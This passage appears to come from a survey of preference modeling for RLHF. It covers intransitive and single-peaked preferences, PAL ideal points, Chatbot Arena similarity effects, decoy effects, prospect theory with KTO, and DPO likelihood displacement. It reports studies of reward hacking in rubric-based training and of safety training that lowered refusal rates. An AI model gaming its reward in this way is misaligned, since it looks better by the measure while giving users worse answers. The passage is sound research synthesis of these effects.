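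But the "majority" in this theorem is a single vote. Suppose we choose one of the twenty labelers at random for each of the three pairs. A, the majority favorite, wins both of its comparisons only 30% of the time, while B wins both of its comparisons 43% of the time. The theorem guarantees that the rewards are consistent with the recorded labels, which may not reflect what most people prefer. If one labeler instead ranks all three responses, as in InstructGPT, A comes first 55% of the time.

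The same condition causes the overfitting that Azar and colleagues describe. In one of their experiments, each of three pairs had one label, and together the labels ranked A above B above C. DPO recovered this order, but it gave A nearly all the probability for every β they tried, so the reference policy had almost no effect.

Chen and colleagues proved that IPO never reverses the order of two responses if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and developers draw the two responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution. Their analysis of DPO leads to the same conclusion. The result holds even if some responses appear much more often than others. But groups with mixed tastes can violate strong stochastic transitivity, as the snack choices did.

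The argument by Sun and colleagues that only the order of the rewards matters depends on three conditions:

- Every response has a true value.
- Labelers choose the better response at least half the time, and more reliably when the difference in value is larger.
- Developers use the reward to pick the best of several responses, or in a similar way that depends only on order.

There is a proof that a reward model that agrees closely enough with the labels will also usually agree with the true order of the responses. The theorem requires the model to match more than 85% of the labels, which is hard to achieve with real data. If two random labelers agree 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, even a model that always predicts the majority choice can match at most about 84% of individual labels. Real reward models may still order most responses correctly, but this theorem does not guarantee it.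 The theorem also assumes that a true order exists, and there is none when preferences form a cycle.

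## When more of a quality is not better

Preferences can rise and then fall with some quality, such as length. Unlike cyclic preferences, these have a consistent order, so a single reward can represent them. Reward models can still get them badly wrong if the reward has too simple a form or the training data cover too narrow a range.

### Peaks and ideal points

Someone following a recipe wants more detail until they know enough to cook the dish, a point economists call satiation. If further detail then makes no difference, the preference is still monotone, because more detail is never worse, but if it annoys the cook, the preference is non-monotone. A preference is single-peaked when one level is best and liking falls steadily on both sides of it.

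The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a model of such preferences in 1950. Every option has a position, every person has an ideal position, and people prefer the option closer to their ideal. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, give a version for noisy choices:

P(A over B) = h(distance(B, ideal)² − distance(A, ideal)²),

where h is an increasing function that equals one half at zero. If h is the logistic function, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward based on distance, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in a later version of the same work. One person with a fixed ideal point therefore satisfies every transitivity condition that Bradley–Terry implies.

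The reward for length is −(x − a)², where x is the number of words and a is the ideal. The reward gap between responses of x and y words is (x − y)(2a − x − y). The longer response has the higher reward exactly when the average of the two lengths is below the ideal. A choice between two lengths therefore shows only whether the ideal is above or below their average.

### Data from one side of the peak

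Suppose a user likes 200-word answers best and likes an answer less the further it is from that length. The training data contain only answers of 50, 100 and 200 words. The table compares the user's true reward for each length with a fitted reward that rises by 1 whenever the length doubles.

| Length in words | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's true reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
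| Fitted reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The fitted reward reproduces every choice rate in the data: 73% for 100 words over 50, 73% for 200 over 100, and 88% for 200 over 50. It also predicts that the user will choose 400 words over 200 in 73% of cases, but the true rate is 5%. The user likes the 400-word answer least.

More comparisons of the same three lengths would not reveal the mistake. The midpoints of the pairs are 75, 125 and 150 words, so the choices show only that the ideal length is above 150. Comparing 200 words with 400 would show that it is below 300.

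Training a policy on the fitted reward would make it produce 400-word answers too often. If the reference policy gives all four lengths equal probability and β = 1, the best policy for the fitted reward produces them 64% of the time, compared with 3% for the user's true reward.

A neural network could learn the peak from data that included longer answers, but optimisation can then lead the policy to produce even longer answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a dataset of human choices, describes a reward model that was trained on English comparisons and favoured longer responses. Because of this preference, reinforcement learning made the policy's responses substantially longer than those in the reward model's training data, which gave no evidence of how people would judge responses of that length.

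Developers who try to remove a reward model's bias toward long answers can overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models whose developers had curated the training data to remove this bias, and found that the curation could make them score concise wrong answers above correct ones.

### Rewards that add up scores

A reward that is linear in length cannot represent a peak, even with data from both sides of it. Suppose the same user compares 200 words with 100 and 200 words with 300 equally often, and always chooses 200. The best-fitting weight on length is zero, so length has no effect on the reward, even though the user chose by length every time. Adding a squared term allows a peak at the preferred length a, because −(x − a)², where x is the length, expands to 2ax − x² − a², which is a weighted sum of x and x² plus a constant.

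Jahan and colleagues fitted a linear model to people's choices between long answers, using nine quality scores. It predicted 68% of the choices in the test set, about as many as GPT-4o did. Coherence had a weight of 0.59 and completeness 0.41, but relevance had a weight of −0.31. Taken literally, the negative weight means that an answer improves as it becomes less relevant, if its other scores stay the same. The researchers suggest that overly detailed answers scored well on relevance but people chose the other answer. Overlap between the scores could also explain the negative weight. If relevant answers tend to be coherent and complete, the weights on those two qualities may be too high, and the negative weight on relevance may offset some of the excess.

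Developers also build linear rewards by hand. In rubric-based training, a judge model checks a response against a list of criteria, and the reward is usually

reward = total weight of the satisfied criteria / total weight of all criteria.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging the scores as the default. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. For example, if one critical criterion has weight 5 and five easy ones have weight 1 each, a response that meets only the critical criterion and a response that meets only the easy ones both score 0.5.

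Satisfying another desirable criterion never lowers this reward. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists monotonicity in rubric performance as a design requirement. A rubric can still favour a moderate length if one criterion asks for 150 to 250 words, or if another penalises padding. But rubrics may give such criteria little weight. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues classified the criteria for 500 prompts. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

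They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with rubric rewards. Three stronger models compared its answers with those of the original model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Training may have pushed completeness past the point where more of it improves an answer, but factual correctness also fell by 0.85, which could account for part of the drop in quality. The judges were language models, so the result does not directly show what people would prefer.

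A rubric reward can be nonlinear and still have no peak. *MatrixReward* (2026) replaces the weighted average with distances to two reference profiles, and averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 59.8 for the weighted average. In one variant, the reference profiles are the highest possible scores and zero. Raising the score on any criterion then moves the response closer to the top profile and further from zero, which always increases the reward.

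### Pooling people with different ideals

We saw earlier that majority choices cannot form a cycle if people disagree only about the best length. This is a special case of a theorem that the economist Duncan Black proved in 1948. Suppose we can put the responses in a single order along which everyone's preferences are single-peaked. If the number of voters is odd, majority choices are then transitive, and the median voter's favorite response beats all the others.

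The majority winner need not have the highest average reward. Suppose three users' ideal answer lengths are 100, 200 and 600 words. A 200-word answer wins a majority vote against any other length, and beats a 300-word answer by two votes to one. But if each user's reward falls in proportion to the squared distance from their ideal, the average reward is highest at 300 words, the mean of the three ideals.

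The guarantee no longer holds when there are two qualities. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each have an ideal length and an ideal number of examples, and a difference of one example counts as much as a difference of 100 words. The table gives the squared distance of each response from each person's ideal, so smaller numbers are better.

| Response | Ana's ideal: 200 words, no examples | Ben's ideal: 500 words, one example | Cal's ideal: 200 words, three examples |
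|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 words, no examples | 1 | 17 | 10 |
| B: 500 words, no examples | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| C: 300 words, three examples | 10 | 8 | 1 |

These distances give the three people the same rankings as in the earlier example, so their votes again form a Condorcet cycle, even though a simple distance-based reward fits each person perfectly. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that such cycles are typical when people care about several qualities and judge options by distance. Usually no option beats all the others, and a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other.

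### Evidence of peaks in what people like

To find a peak, researchers need to test at least three levels of a quality. The clearest example is a study of warmth, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B by adding different amounts of a fixed pattern to its internal activations. The versions ranged from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's normal behavior) to +1 (very sociable, with simulated emotions). The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to the versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

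On average, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones. But the ratings followed an inverted U, with engagement highest at the +0.5 setting and lower at +1. A separate study with 297 people found little loss of coherence at any setting, so incoherence probably does not explain the drop. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the warm and cold versions.

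The warm versions' advantage in engagement also faded, from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 points by the twentieth. A reward fitted to first impressions would therefore overstate how much people like warmth over time.

Because each participant used only one version, the inverted U describes the population and may not describe individuals. Average liking can peak at a middle level of warmth even if no individual's liking does. For example, each increase in warmth might raise some people's liking by less than the last increase did, while lowering other people's liking by more.

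Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at +0.28, which is on the rising side of the curve. Comparisons between such models could therefore suggest that warmer is always better, just as the comparisons of 50, 100 and 200 words did for length.

Evidence on length comes from a larger but less controlled dataset. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 responses from 21 models. Up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated each response from 1 to 100. After adjusting for other features and for which model wrote the response, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. However, the analysis used a single coefficient for the logarithm of the word count, so it could show ratings rising or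 falling with length but not peaking. The median response had only 57 words, so most responses may have been shorter than the length at which ratings would start to fall.

The best length also seems to vary. Length had a stronger effect on ratings when the prompt was longer and when the conversation was about a controversial topic. About 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at least once, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Participants who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

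Answers that people prefer are not necessarily better for them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the clinical answers that won comparisons were systematically longer but no safer. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that every extra 100 words from an AI tutor was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding afterwards. The tutor may have written more when students were already struggling, so this does not show that length caused the difference.

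Replacing human annotators with language models could exaggerate the preference for length. In Jahan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 cases, and in 248 of those it picked the longer answer while people preferred the shorter one.

Where an AI hedges seems to matter as much as how much it hedges. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges only to an AI's wrong statements, and people's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%. When the hedges instead followed the model's own uncertainty, some correct statements were hedged too, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. The experiment measured acceptance, not liking, and compared only hedged and unhedged statements, so it could not show whether liking peaks at some intermediate amount of hedging.

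Chen, Zheng and Zhu found almost no overall link between caution phrases and ratings. People may not have cared about the phrases. But a linear coefficient would also be close to zero if people liked a moderate amount of caution, or if some wanted more and others wanted less.

Whether agreement with the user is desirable also depends on context. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that preferred responses were only somewhat more validating than rejected ones. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates flattering behaviour into excitement, which people viewed positively, obsequiousness, which they viewed negatively, and uncritical agreement, which they viewed as neither inherently good nor bad. These results suggest that a single "agreeableness" score would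 combine qualities that people judge differently, but they do not establish an inverted U.

### Reward models with personal ideal points

PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, applies Coombs's model to AI preferences. In one version, it works as follows:

1. A neural network turns each prompt and response into a point in a space that all users share.
2. The model learns a small number of typical ideal points, called prototypes.
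3. Each user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes.
4. The model predicts that the user will prefer the response closer to their ideal point.

For a new user, the developers keep the network and the prototypes fixed and learn only the weights, so they need few comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this approach to political science and psychometrics, where researchers have long used ideal points to describe how people differ.

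PAL's main addition is a separate ideal point for each user. An ordinary neural reward model could also represent any preferences that PAL allows a single user to have. Because the network learns the space containing the ideal point, preferences need not peak at some value of a familiar quality such as length. If the ideal point lies beyond all the responses, preferences within the data are monotone.

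PAL works well when researchers build clear groups into the data. Chen, Rege and colleagues added color filters to pairs of images and simulated two groups that favored different filters. PAL predicted 95.2% of the choices, while a single shared reward predicted 75.4%. On real choices between summaries of Reddit posts, however, going from one prototype to five raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 59.7%. The researchers suspect that strict instructions to labelers remove much of the variation in taste from such datasets.

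Chen, Chen and colleagues later reported that PAL reached 92.8% accuracy on Reddit summaries, and 91.6% for new users after ten comparisons each. Standard DPO reached 58.9% and 55.4%. But this version of the dataset used length to define the preferences, with a majority group preferring longer summaries and a minority preferring shorter ones. Both groups' preferences are monotone in length, so the result shows that PAL can tell the groups apart, but doesn't test whether it can learn a preference that peaks at an intermediate length.

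In *SynthesizeMe!*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested PAL on 467 real users, using comparisons chosen because model judges disagreed about them. Depending on the size of the underlying model, PAL predicted 57% to 61% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 54% to 57% on PRISM, the dataset that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed. Another personalised method, variational preference learning, reached 55% to 57% on Chatbot Arena and 58% on PRISM. The margins of error on Chatbot Arena were nearly six points, so PAL had no clear advantage there.

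Individual ideals may be hard to learn from the few choices each person made in PRISM, where participants had a median of six conversations. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found stable differences in how much people valued length, but adding personal information to their model improved its predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points. A better model of everyone's shared preferences improved predictions by 1.11 points.

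## Choices that depend on similarity, context and reference points

Giving each user an ideal point changes the reward but keeps the usual choice rule, in which the probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. But people's choices can also depend on how similar the two options are, which other options they see, and what they compare an outcome with.

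### Why near-copies are easy to tell apart

The economist Gerard Debreu gave an early counterexample in a 1960 review of Luce's book on choice. A listener may hesitate between two very different pieces of music, yet choose easily between two recordings of the same piece, because the recordings differ in only a few details. The same applies to the child with the bicycles and the pony.

In 1961 the psychologist Frank Restle proposed a formula for such choices. Each option is a bundle of good features, and the features that two options share cancel out:

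P(A over B) = value of A's unique features / (value of A's unique features + value of B's unique features).

Suppose A and B are two drafts of the same answer. They share features worth 10, A has further features worth 2, and B has further features worth 1. C is a completely different answer with features worth 12. People then choose A over C 50% of the time and B over C 48% of the time. From these rates, Bradley–Terry predicts that they choose A over B 52% of the time, while Restle's formula gives 67%.

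In a 1969 study, Tversky and Russo asked people which of two shapes had the larger area. For the same difference in area, people answered more consistently when the shapes were alike. He and Natenzon's moderate utility formula allows for this because it divides the difference in value by the distance between the options.

### Related models in Chatbot Arena

Language models come in families of near-copies, so a leaderboard that gives each model one score should misjudge the comparisons within a family. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes between 129 models. They added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

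log-odds(A over B) = k × (score of A − score of B).

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models, excluding ties. A multiplier above 1 means the votes are more one-sided than the scores imply. The table also shows their estimates from a smaller set of votes on newer models.

| Relation between the two models | Example | k, votes from 2023–2024 | k, votes from 2025 |
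|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Generations from one lab | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 1.12 | 1.17 |

At k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between it and Llama 3 8B, although the two models' results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%.

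The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted. Voters called 44% of comparisons between versions a tie, and 35% of those between unrelated models. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, the three multipliers for 2023–2024 fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Voters therefore seem either to see no difference between near-copies or to agree unusually well on which is better.

This result counts against Xing's favored explanation for the cyclic part of the Arena votes. If voters overlooked the differences between models that are hard to tell apart, votes between near-copies should be less decisive than the scores imply, but they are more decisive. Similarity in wording also predicted decisiveness better than similarity in meaning, which fits the idea that voters compare the details that differ. But the votes cannot show whether this happens within a single judgment. Voters may instead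 disagree about qualities that related models share, which would affect comparisons with unrelated models but cancel out between related ones.

Correcting for family relations barely changed the leaderboard order. The average model shifted by 2.2 Elo points and no model by more than 8, partly because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. No two related models swapped places. Like uneven attention, this kind of similarity changes the size of a majority but not which option wins it, so it cannot create a cycle.

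The problem may be larger for reward models, because two responses sampled from the same policy are often near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for same-policy pairs in a dataset of human choices between summaries. The training portion alone did not show the effect, so they treat the question as open.

### What happens when a third option appears

Bradley–Terry has a natural extension to larger menus, which Luce proposed in 1959:

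P(A from the menu) = exp(r(A)) / sum of exp(r) over every option on the menu.

When we divide the probability of A by that of B, the sum in their denominators cancels, so the odds between A and B don't depend on which other options are available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) show why independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails for text. Suppose a chatbot guesses a person's favorite pet, and half of people choose "dog" while the other half choose "cat". If we add "feline" as a third option with the same reward, a formula that assumes IIA predicts that people will choose each word a third of the time. But dog lovers have no reason to change their answer, so "dog" should keep its half, and "cat" and "feline" should get a quarter each.

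The error can reverse the ranking in a learned reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and each query shows two answers of the popular kind and one of the less popular kind.

1. The 60% split their choices between the two popular answers, so each gets 30%.
2. The third answer gets 40%.
3. To match these shares, the fitted reward of the third answer must be log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 higher than that of each popular answer.

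With one answer of each kind, the shares would be 60% and 40%, and the popular answer's reward would be 0.41 higher.

Xu and colleagues reproduced this with a real reward model. They used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, looking for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. When each query showed one answer from each model, the reward model almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher. When each query showed three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, it scored GPT-3.5's higher, although the simulated annotators still picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. Those picks were split among three answers, so each got about 23%, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer.

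Standard RLHF and DPO avoid this failure as long as people choose between two answers at a time. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, also avoids it, because in each pair of one GPT-4 answer and one GPT-3.5 answer, 70% of people would still favor the GPT-4 answer.

Some other methods fail even with pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the range of views in a population, uses the log-probability of a response as its reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer an idea with 100. To match these preferences, the policy must make each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. The first idea then appears only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. Since long answers have more possible wordings than short ones, Xu and colleagues expect inclusive learning to favor long answers.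 DPO avoids this problem because its reward compares the policy's probability with the reference policy's.

The pet example assumes perfect synonyms, and real near-copies have a weaker effect. In that example, adding "feline" raises the log-odds of "dog" over "cat" by 0.69. Bakshi and colleagues had four language-model judges choose among three answers, two of which sometimes came from related models. Replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of answer A raised the log-odds of the other answer, B, over A by 0.10. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, which chance could explain, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Much of the 0.10 shift may therefore come from related models doing well on the same prompts.

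### Decoys and the attraction effect

Regularity is a much weaker condition. It requires that adding an option to a menu never makes people more likely to choose one that was already there. Choices among "dog", "cat" and "feline" satisfy it. So does any mixture of rankings, because the option a ranking puts first in a larger menu also comes first in every smaller menu that contains it. A violation would therefore rule out even a chooser like Jim's advisor, who follows a different transitive ranking each day.

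*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) found such violations. In the study, 153 business students chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, with each option described by two numbers. In one version of the beer question, the target cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while the competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Some students also saw a decoy that cost $1.80 and was rated 40. The target is clearly better than the decoy, but the competitor is not clearly better, because it costs more.

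In comparisons between students who saw different menus, adding a decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points, though only about 2% of choices went to the decoy itself. Decoys that extended the range of the target's weaker attribute raised its share by 13 points. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share fell only from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier choices.

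This pattern, called the attraction effect, is the opposite of the similarity effect on menus, because the decoy helps the option it most resembles. One explanation is that the decoy's rating of 40 makes the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller. Another is that the target is clearly better than the decoy, which gives people a reason to choose the target.

Dozens of later studies found the attraction effect, but nearly all described every option with numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies with more realistic options, such as drinks to taste and photographs of views, and found no effect in any of them. They also failed to replicate five published studies that had reported the effect with realistic options.

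Further experiments varied only how the options were presented. When the chances of winning two gambles were written as numbers, adding a decoy raised the target's share of choices from 14% to 28%. When the same chances were drawn as shaded parts of a wheel, the share went from 24% to 26%. In a choice between televisions, a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when a number described picture quality. When a photograph showed the quality instead, the share fell from 53% to 35%, but a larger follow-up did not confirm this fall.

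Language models can also show the decoy effect. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), adding an inferior candidate, the decoy, shifted the models' choices between the other candidates. As with people, the result depended on how the decoy compared with the target, the candidate it was meant to favor. GPT-4 showed no effect in a first test where the candidates were mechanical engineers.

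Labelers who read whole answers probably resemble the people tasting drinks more than the students comparing two numbers. The attraction effect also requires at least three options, so it cannot distort a labeler's choice when only two are shown.

### Rating, choosing and expectations

The preferences people express can depend on how they are asked. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a gamble with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first but put a higher price on the second. Because of such preference reversals, a dataset of ratings and a dataset of choices from the same people can imply different rankings.

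*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges, both when they compared two responses directly and when they scored each one separately. The researchers took pairs of responses from the MT-Bench benchmark and rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges then switched to that response in about 35% of cases with direct comparison, but in only 9% with separate scoring.

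In another test, both responses followed all the formatting instructions that the judges were supposed to check. The judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Tone probably decided the choice, since nothing else separated the responses. Scoring is not necessarily better than direct comparison, because a judge that gives many responses the same score can miss real differences.

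Choices can also depend on labelers' beliefs about the system being trained. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer road. A labeler who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road, while one who expects mistakes will prefer the long one. In an experiment, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Two labelers with the same goals but different beliefs can therefore give opposite answers, and a reward model trained only on those answers will treat the disagreement as a difference in values.

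### Gains, losses and probability

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes how people value risky outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, such as their current wealth. In the revised version, the typical value function is

v(gain of x) = x^0.88 and v(loss of x) = −2.25 × x^0.88.

The exponent means that a second $100 feels less valuable than the first. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. Both numbers are medians, and individuals vary.

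People also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, use the example of an 80% chance to win $100 and a 20% chance to lose $100, which is worth $60 on average. With the 1992 estimates for a typical person, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Winning $100 has a value of 57.5, and losing $100 has a value of −129.5.
2. The 80% chance gets a weight of 0.61, and the 20% chance gets a weight of 0.26.
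3. The total is 0.61 × 57.5 − 0.26 × 129.5, or about 1.7 before rounding the weights.
4. A certain gain of about $2 has the same value.

This person would therefore give up the gamble for $2, although it pays $60 on average.

Prospect theory gives each gamble a single number, so a person who always picks the gamble with the higher number has transitive preferences, with no cycles. The 1979 version also includes an earlier stage in which people simplify the options, and Kahneman and Tversky suggested that ignoring small differences at that stage could explain some cycles. Preferences can also become inconsistent if the reference point changes from one choice to the next.

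Peterson and colleagues (2021) raised doubts about whether people value each gamble independently. They collected choices between about 10,000 pairs of gambles and fitted neural networks to the data. Networks that let a gamble's value depend on the alternative predicted the choices better than prospect theory and other models that value each gamble separately. This does not show that the choices were cyclic, because context can change how often people choose a gamble without changing which gamble most people choose.

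### Training on a value function

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, turned prospect theory into a training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization. It needs only a label for each response, desirable or undesirable, instead of a comparison. The reward r is the same log-ratio as in DPO, without the factor β. The value of a response is

λ_D × σ(β(r − z)) if the label is desirable,

λ_U × σ(β(z − r)) if the label is undesirable.

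Training raises the average value. The reference point z is an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference policy, so a desirable response gains value only if its reward rises by more than z. The weights λ_D and λ_U can make desirable responses count more than undesirable ones, or the reverse.

Single labels carry information that comparisons lack, since a comparison cannot show whether both responses are good or both are bad.

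The S-shaped value function also makes the pull on a response strongest when its reward is near the reference point. If β(r − z) is −5 for a desirable response, the pull is about 0.007, compared with 0.25 at the reference point. DPO's pull is 0.99 when the chosen response trails the rejected one by the same amount. Under KTO, examples that the model gets very wrong therefore have little effect on training, which helps if they are mislabeled but hurts if they are correctly labeled and difficult.

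KTO matched or beat DPO in most tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment, it raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems to 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for DPO. KTO's accuracy fell to 42.5% when its value function was made concave everywhere, like DPO's.

These results do not show that people value text as they value money. By default, KTO gives desirable and undesirable responses the same weight (λ_D = λ_U), which leaves out loss aversion. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave undesirable responses twice the weight of desirable ones, close to the human loss-aversion factor of 2.25, the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 30.5. The shape of the loss function may help optimization for reasons unrelated to human psychology.

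Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that KTO handles "intransitive" feedback better than DPO. Their proof concerns contradictory votes on a single pair. If 60% of people prefer A to B but the reference policy strongly favors B, the best DPO policy can still produce B more often, while a KTO update makes A more likely relative to B. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the best DPO policy produces B more often only if the reference policy favors B by more than 58 to 1.

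KTO cannot represent a preference cycle, which is different from a set of contradictory votes. To train KTO on comparisons, developers label each chosen response desirable and each rejected one undesirable, which discards the record of which responses were compared with each other. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. If the pairs are sampled equally, each response wins half of its comparisons, so KTO rates all three as equally good, as Bradley–Terry does.

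Researchers later applied KTO to other systems. For example, *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it for models that do not write text strictly from left to right, *MR-Align* (2025) for the factual accuracy of reasoning models, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) for the control of physical movement.

KTO omits probability weighting because people never see a language model's full distribution of responses. Liu and colleagues added it, and proved that clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change the policy, is a special case of a similar distortion of probabilities. They built a stronger form of clipping into DPO, KTO and another method. Training on a fixed set of good responses usually gives worse results than training on fresh samples from the policy, but their versions closed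 this gap on instruction-following. This shows that the change is useful for training, but the psychological explanation is less certain. Liu and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way as the probabilities of monetary outcomes.

### What the reward scale measures

RLHF maximises the average reward, so the distances between rewards matter as well as their order. The Bradley–Terry model estimates these distances from how consistently people choose, but people can choose consistently because they strongly prefer one option or because the options are easy to compare.

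Suppose two answers are identical except for a typo, and 98% of people choose the clean one. The fitted reward gap is 3.9. Two other answers differ in an important claim that most readers cannot check, and 60% choose the correct one, which gives a gap of 0.4. Fixing the typo appears to be worth almost ten times as much as correcting the claim. A policy would therefore gain about as much average reward from fixing a typo in one answer out of ten as from correcting such a claim in every answer.

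Averaging also assumes that a good response can make up for a bad one in proportion to their rewards. Suppose one policy always gives an answer that just meets a user's expectations, with a reward of 0. Another gets a reward of 1 for 90% of its answers and −5 for the other 10%. The second has the higher average reward, 0.4. But if the user valued gains and losses according to the 1992 value function, with no distortion of probabilities, the second policy would have an average value of about −0.03, and the user would slightly prefer the first.

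More comparisons of the same kind cannot separate strength of preference from ease of comparison, because a reward gap of 3.9 with a multiplier of 1 predicts the same choices as a gap of 0.39 with a multiplier of 10. Bakshi and colleagues could estimate their multipliers only because they used information from outside the votes about which models were related and how similar their answers were. On held-out Arena votes, plain scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and the correction removed roughly half of this error. When they set the correction using older votes and applied it to newer models, the improvement in predicted win rates was too small to distinguish from chance.

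## When training on a preferred answer makes it less likely

If a labeler picks response A over response B and developers train a model on that choice, the model may become less likely to produce A. This can happen even when the labeler's preferences are consistent, because the non-monotonicity here is a property of the training method.

Bareilles and colleagues used DPO to train six Llama models on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-judged comparisons. The six were base and instruction-tuned versions of models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. At each training step, the researchers recorded how the scores of the chosen and rejected responses changed. Each score sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Base models behaved as expected somewhat more often, but the researchers call this pattern far from robust.

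Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and cited six earlier papers that had observed it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that chosen responses lose probability in held-out test data as well as in the training data.

Razin and colleagues reproduced this displacement with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest. Much of that probability went to the opposite answer, with "Yes" among the answers that gained most. Displacement can be harmless if the probability goes to an equally good answer, such as "No" with a space before it.

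This also happened in safety training, when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model had generated both responses in each pair, and for more than 70% of the prompts both were refusals. Training it to prefer one refusal over another made refusals in general less likely.

### The smallest example

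*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect does not require a neural network. Suppose a response's score is a weight w times a single feature, which equals 1 for response A and 2 for response B. If w starts at 1, A scores 1 and B scores 2.

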